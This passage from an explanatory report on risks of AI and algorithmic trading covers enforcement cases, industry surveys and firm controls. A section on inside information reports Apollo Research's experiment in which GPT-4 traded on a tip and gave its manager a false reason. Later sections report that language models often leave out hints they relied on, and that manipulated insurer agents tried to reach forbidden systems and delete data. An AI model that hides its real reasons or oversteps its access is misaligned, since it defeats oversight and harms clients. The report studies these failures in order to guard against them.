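Senior staff could see the positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Before the accident, Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that they complied with a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control such risks. It paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC called its first case under the rule.

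Knight's loss is evidence about testing software and stopping it quickly, though it is often cited as a warning about AI trading. It is still relevant to AI trading because a firm with an excellent forecasting model also needs an order router, and accurate forecasts will not protect the firm if the router keeps buying.

### Two Sigma: altered forecasts

In January 2025 the SEC announced that Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, had agreed to pay $90 million in penalties over vulnerabilities in its forecasting models and a separate breach of rules that protect whistleblowers. The firm had also repaid $165 million to funds and accounts affected by the model problems. According to the SEC, employees knew by March 2019 that too many people could change the settings of some models already in use, but the firm did not fix the problem until August 2023. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied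 the findings.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, a model developer at Two Sigma, secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu allegedly told the firm that these models produced original forecasts, when in effect they had begun to copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

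Researchers would have a reason to copy because firms reward them for forecasts that seem to add something. Copying can harm clients even if the original forecast is good. Suppose a firm averages 20 forecasts with independent errors of the same typical size, but five of them are secretly copies of a sixth. That sixth forecast then has six-twentieths of the weight instead of one-twentieth. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, the typical error of the average rises by 58%. The firm still believes it has 20 independent forecasts, so its positions become larger and more concentrated than it intended.

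West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports that the changes produced about $450 million of unintended gains for some funds, including ones in which employees invested, and about $170 million of losses for other clients. The SEC puts the harm at $165 million or more. Because the gains exceeded the losses, a firm that watched only its total profit might have seen no reason to investigate.

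Federal prosecutors charged Wu in September 2025 with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each of which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025) alleges that Wu received about $23 million in pay for one year because of the scheme. It also alleges that Wu tested models on misleading data before their release and, after the firm found out, made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

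These remain allegations. Wu had sued Two Sigma for defamation in 2023, and was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Both the criminal case and the SEC's civil case still appear to be open. The SEC wants Wu to repay the gains and never again work for an investment adviser.

In this case, a person with permission to change a few numbers could redirect client money for almost two years. A firm can therefore lose control of its forecasts without an outside attack or unexpected behaviour by a model.

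### Claims to use AI

Some firms advertise automated prediction systems that they don't have. In March 2024, the SEC brought its first cases against investment advisers for overstating their use of AI, a practice often called AI washing. Delphia, a Toronto firm, had told clients that its machine learning used their personal data, such as spending records, to help choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had never built a system that could do this, and the firm paid $225,000. Global Predictions, of San Francisco, paid $175,000 after falsely calling itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

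Later that year, the SEC settled with Rimar Capital and two people who ran or advised it, for penalties totalling $310,000. Rimar had raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors by describing an AI trading platform that it did not have.

In these cases, the SEC could compare a specific claim with the firm's actual software, but a vague claim is harder to disprove. An adviser may truthfully say that the firm "uses AI" when it uses AI only to draft emails, and customers may wrongly assume that the AI picks their shares. The law also does not guarantee that an honest seller's forecasts will be good, so clients can lose money even when a firm uses a real neural network and describes it accurately.

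A Manhattan judge sentenced an electrical engineer turned trader to 51 months in prison for stealing from investors, according to Law360's *Fake High-Tech Trader Who Raised $3.7M, Fled, Gets 51 Mos*. The engineer had pitched them a bogus high-tech model for making profits, then fled to Europe.

The largest schemes mostly target ordinary savers. Mirror Trading International, a South African company, said it had a trading bot that made steady profits for its members. The CFTC found that the company had taken at least 29,421 bitcoin, then worth over $1.7 billion, from people around the world, including about 23,000 in the United States. In January 2024 the CFTC warned the public that AI cannot turn trading bots into money machines, and the SEC and other US regulators issued a similar warning the same day.

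Simple arithmetic shows that many of these offers are implausible. A bot that really earned 1% a day would turn $1,000 into about $37,800 in a year and $1.4 million in two, so its owner would have little reason to sell subscriptions. The growth would also stop long before then, because the bot's own orders would become large enough to move prices against it.

Cases like these provide almost no evidence about how well AI can predict prices. They are relevant here because public excitement about automated prediction makes the false claims easier to believe, and real agents that trade from ordinary brokerage accounts may now make a fake agent more convincing.

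### A tip that a model concealed

The US ban on trading on inside information depends on a breach of duty. A finance director who buys shares before announcing good results cheats the company's other shareholders, and a lawyer who trades on a client's secret cheats the client. A friend who trades on the director's tip is also liable if the director gained something by passing it on and the friend knew, or should have known, that the tip was a breach of duty. Someone who overhears strangers discussing a merger by chance is usually not liable. European and British law is stricter, and generally covers anyone who trades on what they know, or ought to know, is inside information.

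These rules are awkward to apply to software because they depend heavily on what a trader knew. Suppose an agent finds a tip in its operator's inbox, buys the shares and reports that it bought them because the company's accounts looked good. The operator may not know that anything illegal has happened. A court cannot imprison the agent, and a prosecutor would have to show that a person was at fault.

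In an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception, GPT-4 usually traded on a colleague's inside tip about a merger. The researchers had told the model that management disapproved of trading on such tips. When the model reported the trade to its manager, it usually gave a false reason based on public information. In reasoning that the manager could not see, it often wrote that the tip was inside information and that it should not mention the tip.

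Nobody had trained or instructed the model to deceive. But the researchers had designed the situation to encourage misconduct, and the model misbehaved less often when they reduced the pressure to perform. The experiment shows that a language model can conceal an illegal trade, but its percentages are weak evidence of how often one would do so in a real firm.

In 2024, Claudia Biancotti and colleagues at the Bank of Italy had a dozen language models play the head of a failing crypto firm who could secretly use customers' money to pay the firm's debts. The models differed widely in how likely they were to do it, so a result from GPT-4 can't be assumed to hold for other language models.

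In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity instead of its words, and included the insider-trading scenario among their tests. When they set their detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of deceptive answers. False alarms could still overwhelm a compliance department. If an agent writes 10,000 honest reports and 10 deceptive ones, and the same rates hold, the detector will flag about 100 honest reports along with about 10 deceptive ones.

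Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Across a broad set of tests, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 secretly broke rules fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. No public prosecution appears to have involved an AI agent that traded on inside information on its own initiative.

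### Why the cases cannot be counted

Confirmed failures of AI trading agents are still few and small. In March 2025, an intruder reached the control panel of AIXBT, an AI agent that commented on crypto markets and had its own digital wallet. The intruder made it transfer 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000. As at Two Sigma, the weakness was in the control over who could give the system instructions. The agents in Nof1's public trading contests lost money, but they did so within the rules. No official inquiry appears to have blamed a market-wide crash on language models.

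A short list of disasters is a poor guide to how often they happen. Suppose the flash crash was the only event of its kind in the 20 years from 2007 to 2026, and the underlying risk was constant. The true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from one every four years to one every 800. The estimate also depends on which events are counted. In October 2014, US government bond prices jumped and fell back within minutes, without any obvious news. Counting that as a second event changes the range to between one every three years and one every 80. The risk has surely not been constant, because the traders and their programs have changed.

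Smaller failures are even harder to count because firms have good reasons to keep them quiet. In October 2011, ten months before its famous accident, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after an emergency drill. Outsiders might never have learned of that loss if the SEC had not mentioned it in its order on the later accident. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many times firms updated a router or changed a model without trouble, and nobody publishes that number.

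Another problem with counts of enforcement cases is that they depend on what regulators choose to pursue. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the SEC now favours "quality over quantity" and has changed its head of enforcement twice in under a year. If the SEC brings fewer cases over false AI claims, sellers may have become more honest, or the SEC may have changed its priorities.

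## Surveys: how much trading firms have handed to AI

Regulators and researchers have asked firms whether they let AI trade, because enforcement cases can't show how many do. The main UK evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth such survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. According to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Whittaker, 2026), the survey was voluntary and closed on 31 July. The answers therefore predate Robinhood's offer of agents to all its customers.

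The regulators published the results on 26 October. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which contained the detailed questions about agents.

### Four levels of autonomy

Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. The survey separated four levels of autonomy:

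| Level | What the agent does | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Helps a person decide | 80% | 84 |
| Action within rules | Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | Acts, but needs human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | Starts and carries out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

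The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have agents at several levels.

A trading system with little autonomy can still be risky. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash, for example, only followed a predefined rule.

At most 9% of the 105 firms, or about nine, used agents or planned to use them within the next year for sensitive activities such as executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers. But many of the firms probably trade very little. A mortgage lender, for example, has few trades to hand over. If only 35 of the firms traded regularly, nine would be about a quarter of them.

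Two firms are also too few to estimate precisely how common broad autonomy is. The 105 firms volunteered for the survey, so they are not a random sample. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 7%.

Most of the AI that firms reported is used outside trading. Productivity and coding agents were the most common kinds. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of all AI systems, and no other area accounted for more than 11%, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026).

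### Automated trading without AI

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private-sector body that writes standards for markets where large institutions trade with each other, also found little autonomy earlier in the year. Its paper *AI in Trading* (2026) draws on discussions with members and describes no fully autonomous AI in trading. Member firms were not thought to be using generative AI, which produces text and other content, to trade directly.

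Many firms already automate most of their trading decisions, and they mostly use AI to improve parts of that process. Most often, AI provides an input, such as a forecast of prices or liquidity, that a conventional program then acts on. Some firms also use AI for steps such as choosing which exchange to send an order to, though many had automated that choice at scale before the recent advances in AI.

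Suppose a program has to sell 100,000 shares over a day, in step with total trading. A conventional version looks up the average percentage of the day's trading that happens in the first half-hour, say 10%, and sells 10,000 shares in that time. A version that uses an AI forecast of 14% for today sells 14,000. Nobody approves the individual orders in either version, and the rest of the code is the same. The firm can truthfully report that AI doesn't decide its trades, although the forecast increased the first half-hour's sales by 4,000 shares.

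FMSB argues that risk depends on the scope and complexity of a task, not on the AI technique. Knight Capital's accident supports this because its router made no forecasts. But the technique matters when a program can learn behaviour that nobody specified. In one of FMSB's hypothetical cases, two firms use reinforcement learning to make markets in corporate bonds. One of the programs might learn that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps its other orders fill, which is a form of market manipulation.

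FMSB also considers the risk of collusion between such programs the same in principle as between two human traders. That seems to understate the problem, because human cartels often leave messages that investigators can find, whereas the programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations colluded without communicating.

The review is well informed about how trading systems work, but it includes no count of firms or trades. FMSB sees no clear need for a separate set of rules for AI, and the review's contributors have an interest in that conclusion because their firms would bear the cost of new rules.

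### One word for many kinds of program

Surveys give different figures for how common agents are. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) covers 352 financial firms that responded between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 52% were at least piloting agentic AI, including 23% that had moved beyond pilots. The UK figure of 80% is much higher, even though it excludes firms that were only planning to use agents.

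Some of the gap may be real growth, since the UK firms answered about half a year later, but different definitions probably explain more of it. The Cambridge researchers define agentic AI as systems that pursue a goal autonomously over a series of steps, choosing tools and revising their approach as they go. The UK survey also counts agents that only help a person decide. The samples differ too. More than a third of the firms in the Cambridge sample had fewer than 50 employees.

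Neither figure is specific to trading. No line of business, including capital markets, accounted for more than 21% of the firms in the Cambridge survey, and four of those firms' five most common uses of AI were in the back office.

Banks use the word "agent" just as loosely. In July, Almazora reported in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026) that major US banks were deploying autonomous agents in trading, treasury and wealth management. Four months later, the Financial Times reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Both reports can be true, because an agent on a trading desk may only prepare research or check documents.

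The word "decide" is nearly as vague as "agent". In 2024 Bridgewater launched a fund of about $2 billion that based its decisions mainly on machine learning, under human supervision. Whether AI decides that fund's trades depends on how often the supervisors change them.

Traders, who have an obvious stake in the question, expect to keep their jobs for some time. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that they cite the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships. Relationships matter most where people negotiate large trades with each other, as they often do in corporate bonds, and much less in shares of large companies, where programs already do most of the trading.

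### Buying from the same suppliers

The survey evidence on suppliers is more worrying than the evidence on autonomy. The table combines figures from Wraight and DIGIT, with third-party systems meaning those that an outside company provides:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of the most important systems | not given | 35% | 53% |

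The regulators warn against reading too much into such trends, because different firms answered each time. Tech Monitor puts the 2024 sample at only 118 firms. The last two rows count systems rather than firms, and the ten firms with the most systems reported 43% of the total, so a few large institutions could have caused much of the change.

Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Only 24% reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for their own systems, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. In the same survey, 40% rated their dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within three years.

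The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. This figure does not cover AI models, which were much less concentrated when the regulators last published a comparable breakdown, in 2024. The top three providers then had 73% of cloud services, 44% of models and 33% of data, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024).

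A cloud failure and a model failure would harm markets in different ways. If a cloud provider fails, many firms may have to stop trading at once. Market makers' quotes disappear and liquidity falls, but forecasts don't change. If a shared model fails, firms keep trading on the same wrong forecast.

Suppose 40 firms buy a news-reading model from one vendor, and an overnight update makes it treat "losses narrowed" as bad news. When a company announces the next morning that its losses have narrowed, all 40 forecasts fall together, even though no firm has copied another and each has tested its own trading rules. If only one firm had made this mistake, the other 39 could have bought the shares it was selling.

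The earlier formula for correlated errors shows how much the number of vendors could matter. Suppose that half the variance of each firm's forecast error comes from its vendor's model and half from its own work, and that different vendors' errors are independent. The forecast errors of two firms then have a correlation of 0.5 if the firms share a vendor and zero otherwise.

| Equal-sized vendors | Chance that two firms share a vendor | Average correlation | Equivalent number of independent forecasters |
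|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.17 | 6 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.05 | 20 |

The last column assumes a very large number of firms, so adding more firms wouldn't help. Extra vendors may help less than the table suggests, because Ross and colleagues found that capable models from rival vendors also tended to deviate in the same direction. Extra vendors would still limit the damage from a faulty update, which affects only one vendor's customers.

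Firms may also share a model without knowing it. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms had built internal workflows on outside companies' general-purpose models. OpenAI supplied 76% of firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%. Two vendors can therefore sell products that run on the same model, and a customer who relies on contractual assurances may never find out. But these shares add up to 168%, so many firms already use more than one provider and may be able to switch if one fails.

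The Bank of England warned in November that shared technologies and providers were making the financial system more interconnected. The Treasury has placed four large cloud providers under direct oversight.

### Traders and savers outside the surveys

The UK survey covers firms that UK regulators supervise. A hedge fund run from New York or a foreign proprietary trading firm, which trades only its own money, can trade in London without appearing in the survey. Eligible firms could also decline to answer.

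These gaps matter because a few firms can dominate a market, as six did in the races that Aquilina and colleagues measured. If one of those six gave an AI agent full control of its trading and took part in the survey, it would add less than one percentage point to the figure for broad autonomy. A survey that gives each firm equal weight can't show how much of the market's trading AI controls.

Firms also have reasons to slant their answers. When a regulator asks about autonomous agents, a cautious compliance department may describe a system as more closely supervised than it is. The Cambridge researchers worry about the opposite bias, because their respondents were often promoting AI within their own firms.

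Surveys of firms also miss agents that belong to customers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under UK financial regulation as their products become able to make investment decisions for consumers. Such an agent might trade through a broker that has never deployed one.

Even a broker may not know whether a customer or an AI agent is using an account. The US broker Charles Schwab, which holds $13.3 trillion of customers' assets, has begun blocking unauthorised agents that log in with customers' details, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026). JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America also restrict outside agents. Schwab can count the agents it blocks, but it may not be able to tell the ones that get through from customers.

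Finally, answers to questions about autonomy are weak evidence of how much firms' trades depend on the same forecasts. Suppose a shared AI forecast values a $50 share at $51. Every trader makes the final decision, giving equal weight to the AI forecast and their own independent estimate. With many traders, their own errors largely cancel out, but half of the shared error remains, and the price settles at about $50.50. These firms would all report that they use AI only for decision support. To detect their dependence on the shared forecast, a survey would have to ask which model produced each forecast and how often traders overruled it.

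## Controls inside firms: human approval, testing and compliance checks

Firms use controls to prevent bad forecasts from causing bad trades. They test a model before using it and restrict who may change it. Software checks each order, and at some firms a person approves it. Other staff watch the trading and can stop it, and firms keep records for later investigations. Most of the evidence on these controls comes from accidents in which one of them failed, because firms seldom publish the errors they catch.

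A hypothetical order shows what each control can do. The firm in the first worked example has $100 million of capital and holds no more than $5 million of any one company's shares. Suppose it gets its forecasts from a vendor's language model, which writes a gain of 0.01% as 0.0001. One night the vendor updates the model, and it starts writing the same gain as 0.01, which the firm's software reads as 1%.

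The real forecast is too small to cover trading costs, so the firm should not trade, but its sizing rule produces a $50 million order for the $50 share. By the earlier formulas, this order would lose about $370,000 on average and put half the firm's capital into one company's shares.

### Testing the model

In independent validation, staff who did not build a model test it before the firm relies on it. They may catch mistakes that the developers overlooked or had reasons to ignore. They could easily catch the change of units by running the new version on a few hundred old news reports, because its forecasts would be 100 times larger than before.

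Validators may not know when a model has been updated. Ren and colleagues point out that vendors update the models they host, so the version a firm validated may not be the one it is running. Language models can also give different answers to identical inputs, so validators can't detect an update by requiring identical forecasts. They could instead run the model on the same set of old reports every morning and raise an alarm if, for example, the average forecast doubled.

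The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The June consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives an example of successful testing at a large international bank, which had built a machine-learning model for its trading business. The bank postponed the model because it did not consistently beat the existing one and its training data did not represent the data it would meet in use. This is a single success that the bank chose to share, so it doesn't show how many bad models pass such tests.

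Independent reviewers can miss simple errors. In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan approved a new model for measuring the risk of a trading portfolio. A spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved its estimate of volatility. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year.

For more than a decade, US regulators advised banks to check whether a model's method made sense, whether it kept working in use, and whether its forecasts matched what happened. New guidance replaced this advice in April 2026. According to Ren and colleagues, it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and rapidly evolving. US banks therefore have current guidance for older forecasting models but not for trading agents built on language models, which are harder to validate.

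### Controlling who can change it

Restricting changes to trading systems helps guard against failures like those at Two Sigma, where a developer allegedly altered models already in use, and Knight Capital, where nobody checked an eighth server that still had old code. A firm can require a second person to approve every change. It can also run software that computes a short fingerprint of each approved file and compares it every morning with the files in use. This check would have exposed the old code at Knight, and probably the changes at Two Sigma if it had covered the models' settings as well as their code.

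Neither safeguard would stop the faulty order, because the change happened on the vendor's computers. The firm could ask the vendor to keep one version available unchanged or to give notice of updates. Some international banks already include such notice in their contracts, according to the FSB.

AI agents also need limits on what they can access. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a large life insurer whose tests showed that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. An agent that lacks the necessary permissions can do little damage of this kind, even if someone tricks it into trying.

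### Checks on each order

Pre-trade checks are fixed rules that software applies to every order before it reaches an exchange. A size check stops orders that are too large, and a price check stops those far from the current price. An exposure check stops orders that would take the firm's total holdings above a limit.

The faulty order passes the price check because its price is normal, but it fails the size check. If the software rejects the order and alerts someone, the firm will probably find the fault within minutes. If the software instead cuts the order to $5 million without alerting anyone, the average loss falls from $370,000 to about $12,700, but the fault may go unnoticed because the order now looks normal.

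Trimming can therefore hide a larger problem. If the same fault affects 100 similar shares, the firm will buy $5 million of each, or $500 million in total, with an expected loss of about $1.3 million. An exposure limit of $200 million would stop the buying after 40 orders.

Checks that staff can override may fail to stop large errors, as a 2022 accident at Citigroup in London showed. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered the amount in the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings without having to read them all, and the other $189 billion went to a program that would sell it over the day. The program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators later fined the firm £61.6 million and criticised its lack of a hard block, which would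 have rejected the whole order without letting the trader override it.

The US market access rule of 2010 requires brokers that send orders directly to exchanges to run pre-trade checks. Orders from hedge funds that trade through a broker have to pass the broker's checks. The EU's main technical rules, RTS 6, apply to investment firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

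| Control | US market access rule | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | No specific requirement | Required, away from the live market |
| Checks on each order | Credit or capital limits, and blocks on duplicates and wrong prices or sizes | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages |
| Monitoring | Immediate reports of trades to surveillance staff | Alerts within five seconds |
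| Kill switch | No specific requirement | Required |
| Regular review | Yearly, with the chief executive's certification | Yearly self-assessment and validation |

Neither set of rules requires a person to approve each order. Under the EU rules, someone chosen by senior management must authorise an algorithm before the firm uses it. If a firm's checks block an order, the firm may send it only in exceptional circumstances, after risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

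Both sets of rules cover AI because they apply whatever method produced the order. Ren and colleagues add that the EU's markets regulator holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others. But a legal duty does not guarantee a working control, since the US rule was already in force when Knight's accident happened.

### Approving trades and supervising them

The FSB distinguishes a "human-in-the-loop", who approves every decision, from a "human-on-the-loop", who intervenes periodically or when necessary. The main difference is that if the person does nothing, an order that needs approval will wait, while a supervised program will keep trading.

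Automated systems can place orders faster than a person can approve them. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each order can approve 780 in a US trading day, while Knight's router made nearly 1,500 trades a second. Approval is therefore more practical for large or unusual orders. The FSB's draft suggests requiring one or two people to approve an agent's transactions above a certain value.

Human approval may become less common as AI agents spread. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes a shift by 2030 in which people do fewer tasks themselves and more often set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee results.

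An approver with plenty of time could still miss the faulty order because it looks ordinary. After trimming, it is a $5 million purchase with a forecast gain of 1%, in a stock that typically moves 2% a day. The approver would be more likely to catch it if the screen also showed that the model usually recommends three stocks a day and had recommended 100 that morning.

The best experiments on human reviewers come from outside finance. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for target objects in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Bad orders at a well-run firm are probably even rarer than one in 100.

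People also pay less attention when a machine is checking for them. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that usually warned them of events. When the aid failed to warn them, these students responded correctly to only 59% of events, even though their instruments showed what was happening. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

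Experience helps people resist wrong advice from an automated system, but not reliably. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with advice they were told came from AI. The most experienced gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the advice was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Reviewers can also be too sceptical. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use its forecasts, even when it had done better than a person. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better at the task and worsen them when the AI was better.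 A reviewer who second-guesses a good model's forecasts may therefore make them worse. Reviewers might be more useful checking that the news is real and the units are right.

Reviewers also have an incentive to approve orders. Suppose one order in 1,000 is faulty, and a reviewer catches 70% of the faulty orders but wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 orders, the reviewer stops 7 faulty ones and about 100 good ones. Traders will complain about the 100 good orders, while the 3 missed faulty orders may go unnoticed until they lose money.

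The FSB's draft suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything, and rewarding the quality of their decisions. But a long run of approvals could mean that the model is good. Airport security uses a better test, in which software inserts images of fake weapons into luggage scans to measure how many the staff catch. A trading firm could do the same with faulty orders, as long as its software kept them from reaching the market. If a reviewer caught 35 of 50, the firm could estimate a catch rate of 70%, with a plausible range of about 56% to 81%.

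### Explanations and over-trust

Giving reviewers a written reason for each trade can increase their trust in bad advice. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In the same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance by making people think before accepting advice, for example by having them decide before seeing the AI's answer. The designs that helped most were also the ones participants liked least, so a busy trading desk might soon switch them off.

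Explanations may also misstate how a language model reached its decision. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic slipped hints into questions for models that reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

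A language model asked to justify the faulty buy order might write that the company's sales are growing. This could be true, but a misplaced decimal point caused the order. A reviewer would learn more from the raw forecast and the calculation that turned it into an order.

### Watching live trading and stopping it

Live monitoring can catch faults that don't show up in any single order. For example, an alert for an unusual number of purchases would reveal that the firm was buying 40 shares instead of three. If the firm spreads its $200 million of purchases evenly over the trading day, it buys about $510,000 of shares a minute. If a supervisor takes an hour to notice and act, the firm will buy about $31 million of shares in that time.

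The supervisor can then use the kill switch to cancel the remaining $169 million of orders. The firm still owns the shares it has bought and has to decide whether to sell them.

Stopping a program can create new risks. A market maker that has just bought shares may be about to sell futures to offset the risk, and stopping then would leave it exposed to a fall in prices. Staff may therefore hesitate, or try to repair the program while it is still trading, as Knight's engineers did. Firms can prepare by deciding in advance who may use the switch and practising what to do next. The FSB's draft also describes gradual versions of the switch, in which a system hands control back to people without shutting down completely.

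A kill switch also has to work without waiting for the model. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several language models debate each trade. Even in its fastest configuration, it typically took over four minutes to make a decision. A firm building up unintended positions as quickly as Knight did would add about $590 million of long and short positions in that time. They also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. The survey figure covers all uses of AI, so it doesn't show how many trading programs lack a switch.

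### What agents record

After a loss, a firm needs to work out what happened from records rather than from the agent's own account. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that a reviewer would need. The table lists them from most to least often kept by the studies in their survey, and applies each to the faulty order.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning and confidence | A plausible reason to buy |
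| Inputs, with the time each arrived | The news the model read that morning |
| Model version and settings | The overnight update, if the vendor disclosed it |
| Messages between agents | Any message that passed on the false forecast |
| Results over time | Forecasts far larger than the price changes that followed |
| The agent's memory | Later decisions that used the false forecast |
| The reason and authority for each order | The calculation behind the order and the limit that trimmed it |
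| Human approvals and overrides | Who approved it |
| Records from outside the firm | The number of shares the broker has on its books |
| A replay with the same inputs | Whether the model repeats the forecast |

No study in the survey kept all ten records. The most common record is also the weakest evidence, because it is the agent's own explanation. Replays are the rarest, although they could help to separate a lasting fault from a random error.

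Even good records don't make the cause of a failure easy to find. Ren and colleagues cite a test on tasks that several agents had attempted together and failed. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive mistake in only 14.2%. They propose a separate audit agent that works only from records it can't change, though a firm would still have to check its conclusions.

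The survey covers published research, so commercial trading firms may keep better records than it suggests. EU rules, for example, require high-frequency firms to keep detailed records of their orders for five years. Those records show which orders a program placed, but not necessarily the inputs and stored memory a language model had at the time.

### What regulators expected in 2026

UK regulators mostly apply existing rules to AI. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* recommends this approach over a separate set of AI rules. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the regulator's supervision and AI testing programmes. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants clear limits on AI agents to protect consumers.

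The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the system. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and how to control those risks in real time and under stress. Firms should also work out how to recognise a customer's own agent and establish what the customer has allowed it to do.

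This makes it harder for a firm to blame its vendor for a faulty order. But under the FCA's expectations, each firm decides how large an order needs approval and how quickly a supervisor must respond.

The FSB published its final list of 12 practices on 15 October 2026. As DIGIT summarises them, firms should:

1. Align their use of AI with their strategy and appetite for risk, under senior oversight.
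2. Assign clear responsibility for AI and its risks.
3. Include AI in existing risk management, and document its use.
4. Update their controls and skills as the technology changes.
5. Assess the risks and importance of each use before and after deployment.
6. Choose technology that suits the task and its risks.
7. Keep data accurate, complete and secure.
8. Understand how systems produce results, and add controls where they can't.
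9. Test and monitor performance regularly.
10. Match human oversight to each system's risk, complexity and autonomy.
11. Protect AI systems against cyberattacks.
12. Manage their dependence on outside providers.

The first four practices cover the whole organisation, and the other eight cover individual systems. All are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. After the consultation, the FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside providers. GFMA (2026), an industry body, had asked that the practices and case studies not become prescriptive rules. They did not become rules, but the June draft had already described them as a menu rather than a standard.

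This flexibility suits a list that covers both small insurers and global banks, but it makes compliance hard to judge. A trading firm could truthfully claim to follow all 12 practices while its software trimmed faulty orders without alerting anyone.

### Trading agents without the controls

People who build their own trading agents often start from published designs. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for how well they would cope with a market shock:

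| Ability | Full credit | Partial credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate a crash | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| React quickly | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Contain losses | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Recover afterwards | 0 | 7 | 8 |

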